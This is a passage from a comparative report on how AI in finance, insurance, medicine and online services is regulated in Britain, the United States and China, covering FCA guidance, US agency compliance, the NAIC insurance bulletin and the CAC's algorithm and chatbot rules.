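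In January 2026, the FCA had meanwhile launched the Mills Review, a longer-term study of AI in retail finance. The results, published on 6 July, included seven recommendations on how the FCA should adapt. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026) discussed the review in the context of the MPs' criticism. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the review called the UK's framework a "credible foundation for an AI-enabled financial system". Its assessment was less positive for risks that no single firm controls. If hundreds of lenders depend on one underlying model, a flaw in it could affect all of them at once, even if each has passed its own checks.

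The FCA published the promised guidance on 19 October as a web page, *AI in financial services* (2026). It gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, contacts with industry and testing programmes for firms. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples concern the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (the ability to keep services running through disruption). EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that they cover matters such as testing results across customer groups and assigning responsibility, but introduce no new requirements. By then, the FCA was incorporating six of the seven Mills recommendations into its work.

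In November the FCA added a page of expectations on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

The committee had no formal power to obtain any of this, but it made a specific demand, set a deadline and could call officials back for questioning. The white paper's request for guidance came with none of these. Other factors may have contributed, since the FCA was already working with firms on AI and launched its review in the same month as the report. But the guidance appeared within the committee's deadline and covered both subjects the committee had named.

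### What a firm can be penalised for

British financial regulators cannot fine a firm for not following the white paper's principles or the October examples, but they can act if the firm's use of AI breaches an older duty. The failures in the table are invented examples.

| Existing duty | An AI failure that could breach it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty: firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers | An insurer's model underpays vulnerable claimants for months and nobody checks | The FCA can fine the firm and require compensation |
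| Senior managers' duty to take reasonable steps | The responsible manager approves a lending model without asking for test results | The FCA or PRA can fine or ban the manager |
| Operational resilience rules | A bank has no workable substitute when its AI supplier fails | The FCA or PRA can fine the firm |
| Equality Act 2010 | A credit model puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage without justification | Customers can sue; the equality regulator can investigate |
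| Data protection law | A lender trains a model on personal data it had no right to use | The data protection regulator can fine the firm |

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, has the widest reach. It requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to monitor customer outcomes, including differences between groups. A firm therefore cannot defend itself by saying that nobody knew what its model was doing. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) identifies data as a likely source of enforcement cases, because firms may use outdated or unrepresentative data, or the people making decisions may not understand the data's limits.

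The lender with unequal approval rates would also have to consider the Equality Act. If the groups differ by a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, a rejected applicant can argue that the model puts that group at a particular disadvantage. The lender must then show that the model is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Predicting default is probably a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about proportionality, for example whether another model could predict almost as well with a smaller gap in approval rates. Singapore's fairness principle also allows for justification, but under the Act a court can decide whether the justification is good enough. It does so only after the harm, and only if an applicant discovers the pattern and can afford to sue.

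Regulators do enforce personal accountability. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT system, which left many unable to use their accounts. The FCA and PRA fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its outsourcing properly. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who accepts an AI vendor's assurances without question would be in a similar position.

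Cases about AI itself may follow. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial firms, and that lawyers expect a crackdown through supervision and enforcement. The duties in the table are already binding, and many have been enforced, but until the FCA brings a case about AI, it is uncertain how strictly it will apply them to AI.

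### Supervising the suppliers

Britain has gone further than Singapore, where the regulator can put pressure on most AI vendors only through the firms that buy from them. A 2023 statute lets the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The Bank of England, PRA and FCA can then supervise the company's services to financial firms.

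The Treasury designated no critical third parties for three years. In July 2026 it named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (Claims Journal, *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others*, 2026), and oversight began on 13 July (Stanciuc, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*, 2026). In November it added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

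Cloud providers are now under direct supervision, and some of them also develop AI models. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* explains that the Treasury chose the first four because many firms depend on them and a disruption could affect millions of customers. Supervisors can ask whether a cloud service would survive a cyberattack, but the lender still has to assess whether a model running on that service treats borrowers fairly, since financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

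The gap matters because firms buy much of their AI from third parties. In a Bank of England and FCA survey, third-party AI was present in 53 percent of the systems that UK financial firms rated as highly material (reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

The legal power came from financial legislation that was already before Parliament when the white paper appeared, so it did not result from the principles. The Treasury Committee's demand may well have sped up the use of that power, since the first designations came less than six months after the committee's report.

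### The contrast with medical devices

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) received the same five principles as the FCA, but unlike the FCA, it controls whether a product may go on sale. Software that examines photographs of moles for signs of skin cancer, for example, is legally a medical device. It is an offence for a company to sell it without showing that it meets the safety and performance requirements of regulations dating from 2002. For devices in the higher risk classes, an independent body must check the evidence before the product goes on sale.

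An AI developer in this field must therefore meet a binding rule before the first patient uses the product, while a lender can deploy a credit model and account for the results later. The difference comes from the two regulators' statutes and would exist without any AI policy.

The MHRA's rules also have a weakness, because manufacturers can self-certify devices in the lowest class, which includes some software placed there under definitions that predate modern AI. In its April 2024 strategy, the agency planned to move many such products into higher classes. It had begun that reform in September 2021, a year and a half before the white paper, so the government's request again mainly produced a description of work in progress. The white paper had no visible effect on the strength of the rules in either sector.

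### Are the existing duties enough?

The FCA has a serious argument for relying on them. The Consumer Duty concerns results, so it applies to a chatbot, a credit model or an AI agent without a definition of AI. Senior managers' accountability also prevents a firm from blaming the technology. According to WilmerHale's summary of the FCA's position, responsibility must fall clearly within the senior managers regime even when a firm outsources the system. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that the review left both regimes unchanged.

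Critics reply that a duty to achieve good outcomes is hard to follow when nobody knows which precautions count as reasonable. Not all of them want tougher regulation. In the analysis that LawFuel carried, Latham & Watkins writes that firms welcomed the FCA's refusal to make AI rules but found it hard to apply existing rules to new uses. Tisbury's *Regulating AI* (2025) described guidance as scarce, although the FCA was then planning a statutory code of practice with the data protection regulator. The industry body TheCityUK asked for "targeted clarity" on both regimes in its submission, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*. Some of its members wanted non-binding examples for specific situations, while others thought the FCA should add explanation only where there was a proven problem.

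The October examples partly address this criticism, because a compliance officer can now compare the firm's practices with cases the FCA considers good or poor. The officer still cannot be sure that following a good example will be enough, or which measure of fairness the lender in the earlier example should use. Singapore's guidelines also leave the choice of measure open, but they will call for an inventory from every firm that uses AI. In Britain, SS1/23 calls for one only from the larger banks. A small British lender has to infer from a general duty that it probably needs one.

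On balance, the FCA is right that the duties cover most of the harm a regulated firm could do with AI, and that new AI rules would add little to its power to punish. The critics are more convincing on prevention. A firm that has to guess what is reasonable may do too little, or may give up a useful system out of caution, and a fine years later would not correct either mistake. A published enforcement decision on an AI failure would clarify the standard more than another set of examples, but the FCA can publish one only after a firm has got something badly wrong.

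Neither duty helps a customer who takes financial advice from a general-purpose chatbot, because the FCA regards such chatbots as outside its remit. EconoTimes reported on a July 2026 survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. In it, 44 percent of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. The FCA has asked the providers for clear disclaimers but set no deadline. After the Mills Review, it also committed to examining the boundary of its remit within three to six months, so the result should come between October 2026 and January 2027.

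## United States: an instruction agencies ignored and an insurance text states adopted

In the United States, federal agencies were legally bound to follow a presidential order and had a deadline, but most of them published nothing. By contrast, about half the states adopted a voluntary text for insurance regulators, and examiners in some of those states now ask insurers for lists of their AI systems.

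### The order and the memorandum

When these events began, several orders and statutes served as the US government's national AI strategy, though no single document had that name. One was Executive Order 13859, which President Trump signed in February 2019. An executive order binds federal agencies but not private firms. Most of this one dealt with research, data, technical standards and training. It also required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to advise agencies on regulating AI. Agencies with regulatory powers then had to publish plans consistent with that advice.

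OMB issued its advice, memorandum M-21-06, on 17 November 2020, about 16 months late and two weeks after Trump had lost the election. The memorandum contains ten principles, including fairness, transparency and safety, but its main aim is to keep agencies from needlessly hampering innovation. OMB suggested alternatives to regulation, such as pilot programmes and voluntary standards, so an agency could follow the memorandum without making any rules.

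The plan was a form that each agency had to complete by May 2021. The agency had to list the statutes that let it regulate AI, the information about AI that it collected from firms, and any legal limits on collecting or sharing that information. It also had to report barriers to the use of AI that outsiders had raised, and any planned regulatory action. A full answer from the Department of Transportation, for example, would have shown which safety powers applied to self-driving software and whether the department intended to use them.

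### Five plans from 41 agencies

In late 2022, three researchers at Stanford University checked which agencies had complied. OMB had never published a list of the agencies concerned, so Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, compiled their own. Their list of 41 comprised the cabinet-level departments and agencies, 19 independent regulatory agencies and the foreign aid agency USAID. They looked for each agency's plan at the web address where it should have been posted, through web searches, on the agency's site and in the government's AI library.

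They found five plans, or 12 percent, a year and a half after the deadline. Two contained almost nothing. The Department of Energy had written "None" in every section, and USAID identified no relevant powers or planned actions. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development had posted no plan.

The list of 41 agencies is approximate. The researchers asked a member of the committee that decided which agencies the order covered, but received no answer. A shorter list would not change the result much, because only three of the 15 cabinet departments had posted a plan. Some agencies may have written plans without posting them, but posting was part of the requirement.

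Beyond these plans, Lawrence and colleagues also examined a 2020 order on the government's own use of AI and a statute from the same year. They could confirm implementation of fewer than 40 percent of the 45 requirements in the three texts. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies known to use AI, 23 had not published the list of uses that the 2020 order required.

### Staff, leadership and consequences

Lawrence and colleagues attribute the poor record mainly to agencies' lack of technical experts and of senior officials committed to the task. The vague instructions made this worse, because each agency had to work out for itself whether it was covered. Agencies also faced no real consequence for staying silent, and the researchers cite earlier findings that legal requirements to publish are not enough without incentives or penalties.

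They inferred these causes from public documents and acknowledge other possibilities, such as agencies putting less effort into the policies of a president who is about to leave. That fits M-21-06 well, since Trump had been out of office for almost four months when the plans were due. It is more likely that 36 plans were missing because few officials thought anyone would check than because agencies lacked experts, since writing "None" in five boxes takes no expertise.

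Later events support this view. After the team released its findings in December 2022, eight agencies published a list of their AI uses or an explanation. All but one were subject to a 1990 statute that gives OMB greater authority over agencies' financial management. Publicity and pressure from OMB may have prompted these agencies to publish when the order alone had not, although most were also large agencies with more staff to do the work.

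The Department of Health and Human Services produced the most complete plan, which identified 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions. But the department had already been developing its own AI strategy, and its Food and Drug Administration had an action plan for AI-based medical devices. As in Britain, the best response came from a body that was already working on AI. It is hard to find a rule for firms that resulted from these plans.

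### A second order and a second change of president

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was much broader, and agencies responded better to it. OMB's memorandum under that order, M-24-10, covered agencies' own use of AI and gave them 180 days to publish compliance plans. FedScoop's *U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo* reported in September 2024 that agencies across the government had done so. This time, each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, who could be questioned about the plan, and Biden was still in office when the plans were due.

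The privacy group EPIC reviewed 31 of the plans for *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* and found them mostly vague and detached from real uses. Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) extended the earlier research to 266 agencies. According to FedScoop, the researchers found progress but wrote that governance was still "hindered by limited transparency, resource constraints, and inconsistencies in meeting mandates".

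Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with a memorandum that called for fewer "bureaucratic restrictions" but kept chief AI officers and some safeguards for high-impact uses. Still, twice in four years a new president took over soon after OMB issued its instructions, and an agency that had waited would have lost little.

### Insurance commissioners write their own text

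Executive Order 13859 did not apply to insurance regulators because each U.S. state licenses and supervises insurers under its own statutes. The states' chief insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts texts that have no legal force until a state adopts them.

In 2020 the NAIC adopted principles that AI in insurance should be fair, accountable, compliant with the law, transparent and secure, but set no penalty for violating them. According to Carlton Fields' *In the Big Top Spotlight*, regulators from 15 states developed the principles into a model bulletin in 2023 and published three drafts for comment. The NAIC adopted the final version on 4 December 2023.

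The bulletin chiefly calls for every insurer using AI to have a written programme for managing it. According to Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025), the programme should address governance, notice to consumers, risk management and internal controls, vendors, and answers to regulators' inquiries. An insurer that buys a model for valuing damaged cars, for instance, should decide who is responsible for it, test it, and secure the right to audit the vendor. It can do less for a tool that sorts incoming mail, because the controls should match the possible harm to customers.

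The federal strategy played little visible part in the insurance bulletin. The commissioners modelled their 2020 principles on those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and cited their own principles in the bulletin. The one indirect link to federal policy is that the bulletin allows insurers to base their programmes on the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the federal standards institute. That voluntary framework, which Congress had commissioned in a separate statute, thus had more influence on insurers than the order that agencies were supposed to obey.

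### How the bulletin gets its force

Commissioners issue the bulletin to explain how existing statutes apply to AI. It is neither a model law nor a regulation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The statutes include bans on unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination, which apply to insurers' decisions whether or not they use AI, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Model Bulletin Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024).

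Suppose two drivers have the same record, car and annual mileage, but an insurer using a model charges one of them 20 percent more because of where she buys her groceries. A typical statute on unfair discrimination forbids insurers to treat people differently if they present essentially the same risk. If the insurer cannot show that shopping habits predict claims, the commissioner can fine it and order it to stop. The commissioner could do this without the bulletin, which mainly describes the evidence insurers should have ready. Lacking a written programme does not by itself break the discrimination statute, but an insurer without one will have trouble defending the price.

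These statutes also establish which measure of fairness applies, which Singapore's fairness principle left open. The lender in the earlier example argued that its model treated applicants with the same predicted risk alike. An insurer could make a similar argument under a typical unfair discrimination statute and would often succeed, even if one group paid far more on average. The measure is clear enough to enforce, but it does little for someone whose main complaint is the gap between groups.

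On the outcome scale, the bulletin is a supervisory expectation based on binding rules. It is stronger than the British principles because the officials who issue it also examine insurers and apply the statutes.

### Which states have issued it

By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to the NAIC (2026). Of these 25 jurisdictions, 21 adopted it in 2024, four in 2025 and none in the first four months of 2026. Quarles found that the states that had adopted it by March 2025 had made few or no material changes, so an insurer operating in several of them can largely rely on one programme.

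States moved quickly partly because a commissioner can issue a bulletin without asking the legislature, which also makes adoption a weak sign of commitment. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Update on NAIC's Consideration of AI Model Law for Insurers* (2025) describes how an NAIC working group asked in May 2025 whether the country needed uniform statutory requirements. A model law would give commissioners stronger legal authority, but each state legislature would have to pass it.

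The four most populous states are not on the list of adopters. California, Texas and New York have issued their own texts, as has Colorado. California's dates from 2022 and Texas's from 2020, so neither can have resulted from the model bulletin. Florida is not listed as having issued its own text either, although it has taken part in the work on examinations.

### What examiners ask for

The NAIC has since drafted a set of questions for examiners, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026), the NAIC changed the name to avoid confusion about the document's purpose, because it is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. The September 2026 draft of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* has four parts. The answers in the table are invented.

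| Part | What the insurer provides | A car insurer's answer might include |
|---|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each area of business, and how many models affect consumers or the insurer's finances | Six systems in claims, with two models that affect payouts |
| B | The written AI programme, and where it covers topics such as vendors, complaints and staff training | A programme that the board reviews every year, with vendor testing on page 12 |
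| C | Details of the high-risk models in use | The version and purpose of a model that values damaged cars |
| D | The data behind the models | Repair invoices, photographs and a vendor's price database |

An examiner can start with Part A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI. Otherwise, the answers help the examiner decide what to inspect and how closely. Generative and agentic models are counted separately from older statistical ones. Insurers set the criteria for which models are high-risk, which is a weakness because a company could keep a troublesome model out of Part C by rating it low-risk. An examiner who notices the problem can ask for the inventory and an explanation of the ratings, but might not notice it.

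Twelve states have been trying out the questions since March 2026. Some added them to planned examinations and others sent them as a separate questionnaire, according to the minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). The working group planned to propose a final version for adoption at the association's November meeting.

To limit the effect of the questions, the life insurers' lobby obtained wording stating that they create no new requirements, as Hilton (2026) reported in *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*. The wording matters in court but offers less protection during an examination. In *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Request*, the law firm Foley & Lardner advised clients to treat a request as "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could affect the scope of later examinations.

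Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin*, a 2025 legal analysis, found no significant enforcement in the states that had adopted the bulletin. It is also unclear how much insurers have changed. At the working group's August 2026 meeting, a commissioner asked Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers, whether written procedures were appearing. Imsirovic replied that he had not seen much documentation, and that the answer he heard most consistently was that a human was in the loop. AM Best does not collect this information systematically, so this is one analyst's impression. But an insurer that can say only that a human is in the loop will struggle with Part B.

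### Colorado's regulation

Colorado went further with a 2021 statute that barred insurers from using external consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and certain other characteristics. External data, such as credit scores, shopping habits or social media activity, is information that insurers don't traditionally use. The legislature told the state's insurance commissioner to write the detailed rules.

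The first regulation took effect in November 2023 and applied to life insurers. Amendments in October 2025 extended it to car and health insurers. Covered insurers must have a governance framework with board oversight, an inventory of the data and models they use, testing for unfair discrimination and a process for choosing vendors. They must also report to the state on their compliance.

Many of these elements resemble the model bulletin, although InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers* (2024) describes Colorado's approach as more prescriptive. The larger difference is that Colorado's requirements are legally binding. In a state with only the bulletin, the commissioner has to show that an insurer broke an older statute, for example by charging the two drivers different prices without a reason. In Colorado, an insurer covered by the regulation breaks the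 law if it keeps no inventory, even if no customer has been harmed. The commissioner can then fine the insurer, order it to stop or take away its licence.

The statute also uses a different test of fairness. If external data correlate with race, for example, and lead to disproportionately bad outcomes for one group, the insurer may not use them beyond what the underlying risk reasonably justifies. In 2023 the state drafted a numerical test for life insurers' models. Insurers would have estimated applicants' race from their names and addresses and compared approval rates. A statistically significant gap of five percentage points or more would have led to further tests. A life insurer that approved 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other, like the lender in the earlier example, would have had to look for the cause.

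Colorado's regulation took effect three weeks before the NAIC adopted its bulletin, and the statute is more than two years older, so the bulletin cannot have prompted either. Colorado's commissioner was carrying out an instruction, as the federal agencies were supposed to do in 2019, but this one came from a legislature, named one official and gave that official power over firms.

### Bank regulators withdraw SR 11-7

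Federal bank regulators moved in the opposite direction while the insurance trial was under way. On 17 April 2026 the three main regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management, known by its Federal Reserve reference SR 11-7, with guidance that examiners cannot enforce. The 2011 guidance had set the pattern for the inventories and independent validation described earlier. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied on it heavily.

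The new guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The OCC also withdrew the model risk handbook its examiners had used for national banks, while insurance examiners were trying out a list of questions.

Large banks will probably keep their inventories anyway, because an unreliable credit model costs them money. But supervisory expectations and the insurance bulletin are both easier to withdraw than statutes. If a new commissioner withdrew the bulletin, the bans on unfair practices would remain.

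SR 11-7 appeared eight years before the first US order on AI strategy, and the OCC attributes the 2026 revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. Neither the introduction of this guidance nor its scaling back is good evidence that an AI strategy changed what banks had to do.

### Do federal moves against state AI laws reach insurance?

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that, among other things, set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, told InsuranceNewsNet that the commissioners were confident their work on AI was "necessary, effective and consistent with federal law". Six months later, Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI while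 Congress had stalled.

Congress could override the states, but the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 gives insurance unusual protection. A federal statute can displace state laws that regulate the business of insurance only if it specifically relates to insurance. A general ban on state AI laws might therefore leave the unfair-practice statutes and Colorado's rules in place. Courts would have to decide how far the protection extends, unless Congress named insurance in the ban.

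The effect of a federal ban on state AI rules would also depend on its wording. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026, *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*). Such a ban would be a more obvious threat to California's and New York's laws on frontier developers than to a rule about how an insurer uses a model to set prices.

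States have not waited for the outcome. In early December 2026 Connecticut, which adopted the NAIC bulletin in 2024 and took part in the trial, proposed requiring insurers to test their underwriting and claims AI on an ongoing basis and to have a way to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

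## China: a state plan that set dates for legislation

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an AI plan that set dates for legislation as well as for research and industry. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) calls China the first country to put detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI, in 2021 and 2022. The plan does not seem to be the only source of those rules, since the internet regulator led the drafting and the Communist Party was already worried, before the plan existed, about algorithms that choose what people read.

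### An instruction to officials

China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) classes the plan as government policy. The plan creates no duties for firms, so it is a statement on the outcome scale, but for officials it is closer to an order. The cover notice of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) is addressed to every provincial government and ministry and ends "please carefully implement". The State Council is their superior, and officials' careers depend partly on meeting targets from above.

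The plan also places an implementation office in the Ministry of Science and Technology and calls for responsible units, schedules and annual assessments, according to the translation in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). European Chamber's *China's AI Ambitions* notes that State Council papers have traditionally mobilised local governments and companies quickly. Within five months of the plan's release, the industry ministry had issued its own three-year action plan, whereas most US agencies published nothing in response to their order.

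| By | Goal for laws and ethics | Goal for the core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | An initial system of laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies, and the ability to assess and control AI security | Over 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | A more comprehensive system of laws, regulations, norms and policies | Over 1 trillion yuan |

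The legal goals are much vaguer than the industrial ones. An official can measure an industry's output, but not whether a set of laws amounts to an "initial" system. The plan's passage on legislation names autonomous driving and service robots as fields where safety rules should come quickly, but it does not specify any penalties.

Work on ethics came first. An expert committee connected to the science ministry issued eight governance principles in June 2019 and a set of ethical norms in September 2021. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) lists both texts. Neither binds firms, but in 2023 the ministry and nine other bodies issued trial measures that require organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research to set up review committees.

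### Rules for one use at a time

The main rules for companies came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an agency founded in 2014 whose central task is regulating online content. The CAC could act without a new AI statute because it can issue departmental rules, which bind companies but rank below laws passed by the national legislature and State Council regulations. It based its first set of algorithm rules on existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The Cybersecurity Law had taken effect in June 2017, a month before the AI plan came out.

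| Subject | In force from | Main requirements | Consequences of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Let users switch off personalised recommendations; keep trending lists in line with official values; file certain algorithms | Warning, order to correct, suspension of updates, fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | 10 January 2023 | Label generated content; do not produce fake news; review prompts and outputs | Penalties under existing laws; suspension of services |
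| Generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | Use lawful training data; prevent banned content; pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion | Penalties under existing laws; otherwise a warning, order to correct or suspension |
| Content labelling | 1 September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata | Penalties under existing laws |

This approach lets the CAC correct its mistakes quickly. It finalised the synthetic media rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rule technically covered most generated text, but the CAC had written it with faked videos in mind, and labelling does little to address chatbots that invent facts. By April 2023 the CAC had a new draft, which required training data and output to be "true and accurate", something no developer of a language model could guarantee. The final version, published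 in July, calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and exempts services that are not open to the public in China.

In October 2025, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to include an article on AI, effective January 2026. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily that the amendment provides a solid legal basis for keeping AI trustworthy and controllable (*我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议*, 2026). But the article mostly commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening oversight. It places no specific duties on companies, so a company cannot breach it.

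Meanwhile, the CAC has kept regulating individual uses of AI. On 15 July 2026, it and four other bodies brought in rules for AI companions, services that offer "sustained emotional interaction". Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that providers must remind users after more than two hours of continuous use and intervene in a crisis.

### How algorithm filing works

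The 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms also created an online registry that later rules have reused. A provider must file an algorithm within ten working days of starting a service if the service has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people. The CAC had already used this trigger in a 2018 rule on internet services. It depends on a service's influence and has little to do with how advanced the technology is. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, the rules on synthetic media, generative AI and labelling all refer to the trigger.

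The registry's user manual shows what companies have to disclose. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) reports that a provider names each training dataset and its source, states whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and uploads a security self-assessment. The provider apparently does not hand over its code. The public sees only a short summary. The summary for the trending list on Weibo, a social network, describes a formula that an outsider could have guessed: the score adds up searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an interaction rate.

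When the CAC released the first 30 filings in August 2022, its officials did not necessarily understand the fuller versions of them. At one meeting, employees of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had to explain their algorithms with metaphors and simple language. Filing can also be laborious, since some companies have had to file more than five algorithms for a single app.

Public chatbots face a stricter procedure. Before launching one, a company must assess the model's security and submit the results to the local CAC office, which can run its own tests. In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies to ask the model at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. If the model falls short, the company has to retrain it or filter its output and try again. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions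 that it should not answer.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts the views of Angela Huyue Zhang and Sheehan. Zhang cites lawyers' observation that many firms now merely register their assessments with local offices, while Sheehan thinks regulators have treated registration more like licensing. Both can be right about different products. A shopping app registers its recommendation algorithm after launch, whereas a chatbot whose provider must satisfy officials before the public can use it is in effect licensed.

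The CAC counted 302 filed generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. Filings have continued at a steady pace, with Shanghai alone adding 16 in late July 2026 and 17 in September, according to headlines listed beside Yicai's *全国人大常委会将推进制定备案审查专门法律* (2026). Apple Intelligence had joined the city's list by mid-July, according to another headline there, 21 months after its US launch. Apple also had to find Chinese partners, so the filing does not explain the whole delay.

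### Fines, suspensions and campaigns

The highest fine in the recommendation rule is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), normally the most the State Council allows a departmental rule to set. That amount is trivial for ByteDance or Alibaba, and the CAC's real leverage is its ability to interrupt a service. It used that power in April 2018, before China had any rule specifically about algorithms, when it ordered app stores to block downloads of ByteDance's news app Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app the same month.

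Regulators have enforced the newer rules against smaller companies. In 2024 a district internet office in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing website that had generated banned content, and suspended the site's writing function for 15 days. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI. It reported in June that in the first phase it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items of illegal or harmful content and penalised some 3,700 accounts.

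These rules have therefore reached the top step of the outcome scale, though unevenly. The campaign figures count products, posts and accounts, but do not show how often the CAC acts when a platform hides the switch for turning off recommendations or fails to protect its couriers. Sheehan found that companies had made some changes on courier protection. The delivery platform Meituan states in its filing that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. He also cites anecdotal evidence that couriers' work remains gruelling and precarious.

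Large companies often comply before anyone penalises them. Ten days before the companion rules took effect, *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling customised humanlike agents in their chatbots. A company that expects further dealings with the CAC has good reason to withdraw a feature early if it may break the rules, much as a Singaporean bank follows a guideline it could legally ignore.

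### Medical devices and self-driving cars

In medicine, the binding requirement is older than the plan. Software that marks suspected tumours on a lung scan and suggests a diagnosis is in the highest of China's three risk classes, and the manufacturer needs approval from the National Medical Products Administration before selling it. A company that sells it without approval can be fined 15 to 30 times the value of the goods, far more than the CAC can impose under its algorithm rules. The regulator issued the classification list covering such software in August 2017, a few weeks after the AI plan, but had consulted on a draft in 2016.

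The state plan promoted AI in medicine. The industry ministry's action plan, which DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* translates, set targets for the technology, including for leading imaging systems to detect more than 95 percent of certain diseases by 2020. Developers then needed to know how to prove such performance to the regulator, whose review centre published criteria for deep-learning software in 2019 and fuller registration guidance in 2022. The state plan probably hastened the guidance by bringing more products to the regulator, but it did not create the duty to obtain approval or the penalty for selling without approval.

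Self-driving cars are a better test, because the plan specifically called for faster legislation on them. Ministries issued rules for road tests in 2018, and some cities passed their own regulations. But a national bill with a chapter on autonomous vehicles reached the legislature only in August 2026, nine years after the plan, as Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. The plan's passage on legislation does not mention recommendation algorithms, yet a binding national rule covered them less than five years after the plan.

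### The general AI law

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft Artificial Intelligence Law for the legislature that year. According to Sheehan, Chinese scholars expected the law to build on the existing rules and combine them in one statute. No bill followed, and the State Council's 2025 legislative plan no longer named an AI law, referring only to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

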